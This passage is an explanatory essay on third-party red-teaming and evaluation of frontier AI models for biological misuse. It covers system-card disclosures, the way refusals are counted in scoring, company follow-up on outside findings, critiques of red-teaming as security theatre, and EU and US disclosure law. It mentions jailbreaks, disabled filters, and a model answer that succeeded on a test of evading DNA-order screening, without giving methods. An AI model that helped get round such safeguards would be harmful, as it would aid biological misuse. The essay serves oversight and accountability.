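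The weapons test is harder to judge. Anthropic writes in its summary that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but in the detailed account it writes that participants generally used an earlier helpful-only version. Someone who read only the summary would therefore be wrong about which model the experts had tested. Anthropic calls the earlier version representative but doesn't show how it checked.

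Anthropic's account doesn't include how long the red-teamers spent with the model. That omission matters more here because, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's case that the model can't replace the rarest weapons experts depends on weaknesses that people noticed while red-teaming it. A median uplift rating of 2 out of 4 would be fairly reassuring if the biologists had spent three weeks trying to get the most out of the model, but not if they had spent an afternoon.

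Anthropic lists its protections against biological misuse, which are filters, access controls and a bug bounty, in the same part of the card, and refers readers to its August risk report for why it considers the remaining risk low. It reports no outside attempt to break this model's biological filters in that part of the card. The card therefore gives more information about what the model can do in biology than about how well the filters would prevent misuse.

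#### How a developer counts refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, shows how much one correction can change a result. On a set of virology questions from SecureBio, OpenAI measured a score of 55.8 percent, or 63.1 percent when it counted every refusal as a correct answer. In its own test, SecureBio left out the questions the model refused and got 57.8 percent, though it may not have used exactly the same version.

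On another biology test, OpenAI's adjustment raised the score from 63 to 90 percent, past the threshold of 80 percent. The adjusted score is a conservative estimate, since it assumes the model knew the answer to every question it refused. If OpenAI had published only the unadjusted score, readers would have thought the model fell well short of the threshold.

OpenAI also reports that one of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen get full credit on a test of evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Along with this success, it reports that SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, so it remains uncertain whether the approach would work in practice.

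SecureBio had access to a helpful-only version of the model and two versions with safeguards, and it examined how the model refuses requests. But OpenAI's account of this work gives only results about capabilities, so readers don't learn what SecureBio found about the safeguards.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

A clear report does little good if the developer ignores it. In November 2026, Harvard University's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three co-authors studied what companies and governments did after outsiders reported problems.

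The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning they came from empirical tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

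They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent, they found no such response. They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced government policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

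The main limit of this method is that it misses responses that a company doesn't publicly connect to the findings that prompted them. A company might fix a jailbreak quietly so that attackers don't learn about it, or announce a stronger filter without crediting the people who showed that the old one was weak.

If the documented responses are real, companies acted on at least 25 of the 179 findings and may have acted on all of them, so 86 percent is the most they could have ignored. The study also covers all the risks in developers' frameworks, so the share for misuse alone may differ.

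The error can also go the other way, because a documented response may not work. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the UK AI Security Institute could verify the company's fix. Public records can show that a company announced a fix, but somebody has to attack the model again to find out whether it works.

If a company fixes a flaw privately, the public has no more evidence of the fix than if the company had done nothing, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on outside testing for reassurance. Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and they recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A developer could voluntarily adopt a simple version by publishing each serious finding, with the date of the fix and the name of whoever retested it, once publication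 no longer helps attackers.

### Red-teaming as security theatre

Some critics think red-teaming can reassure the public without making anyone safer. Feffer and colleagues raised this worry in January 2024 in a paper subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" The red-teaming exercises they compared differed in what the teams tested, in the decisions that followed, and in their purpose, which was often vague. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre.

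In a related criticism, Majumdar and colleagues argued in July 2025 that AI companies mostly use red-teaming to look for flaws in individual models, although it began as a way to challenge an organisation's assumptions. A team can spend months testing a model's answers without asking whether the company would notice an attack.

A red-team test could end up being just for show. A company might hire impressive testers for two weeks, fix the jailbreaks they find, and announce that they made thousands of attempts. If no result would have delayed the launch, the test had no effect on the decision to release the model, though the fixes may still have helped.

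A developer can say before the test what result would change its decision, and report afterwards what it did. STREAM has criteria for this, and in one of its examples a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent on a laboratory test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would lead to further testing. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before launch, and any notable disagreements.

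Developers can set thresholds for red-team results as well. Anthropic stated how many experts would have to give Claude Mythos Preview the top uplift rating to meet the threshold, so readers can check whether the company followed its own rule.

Thresholds don't answer the criticism completely. The developer usually sets them, and OpenAI admits that it found this difficult for its newest biology tests, for which it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A developer can also stop using a test. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests on which Astra crossed the threshold for its "High" level in biology, because models may have become too good for the tests to be informative. That reason is sensible, and OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway, but readers should check what replaces a test when a model has just crossed its threshold.

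A threshold for the model also doesn't address Majumdar and colleagues' concern about the wider system. Anthropic's biological filters were off for its contractors, and no limit on jailbreaks would have revealed this, so follow-up has to include checking that the safeguards are running.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on an internet forum, argues that evaluations are harmful because they move the burden of proof away from AI companies. The post argues that caution should be the default when experts disagree even about the basic facts. This objection is strong when a company may release a model unless an evaluator finds a danger, because failing to find one proves little. It is much weaker when the company has to make a safety case, because the company then needs positive evidence that the risk is low, and a red team that finds nothing supplies only part of that evidence.

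### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't require outside testers, but the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for independent external evaluators unless the model counts as similarly safe to another model or the company searches for evaluators and can't find any.

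Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. It must include any available reports from the external evaluators, or explain why there were none, and describe the access and resources the evaluators had. For each relevant evaluation, signatories must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that officials can judge some of the evidence themselves. Signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

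California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they assess catastrophic risks but doesn't require outside testing. They must publish a framework that covers how they use third parties to assess these risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators, even if they involved none.

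The California law does cover the last item on the list of what a reader needs. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it will also require large developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators but won't require them to hire any.

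A company could obey both state laws and still leave out how long the outside testers worked, which version of the model they tested, and who paid them. In the EU, officials may receive much of that information, but the public would have to rely on the system card.
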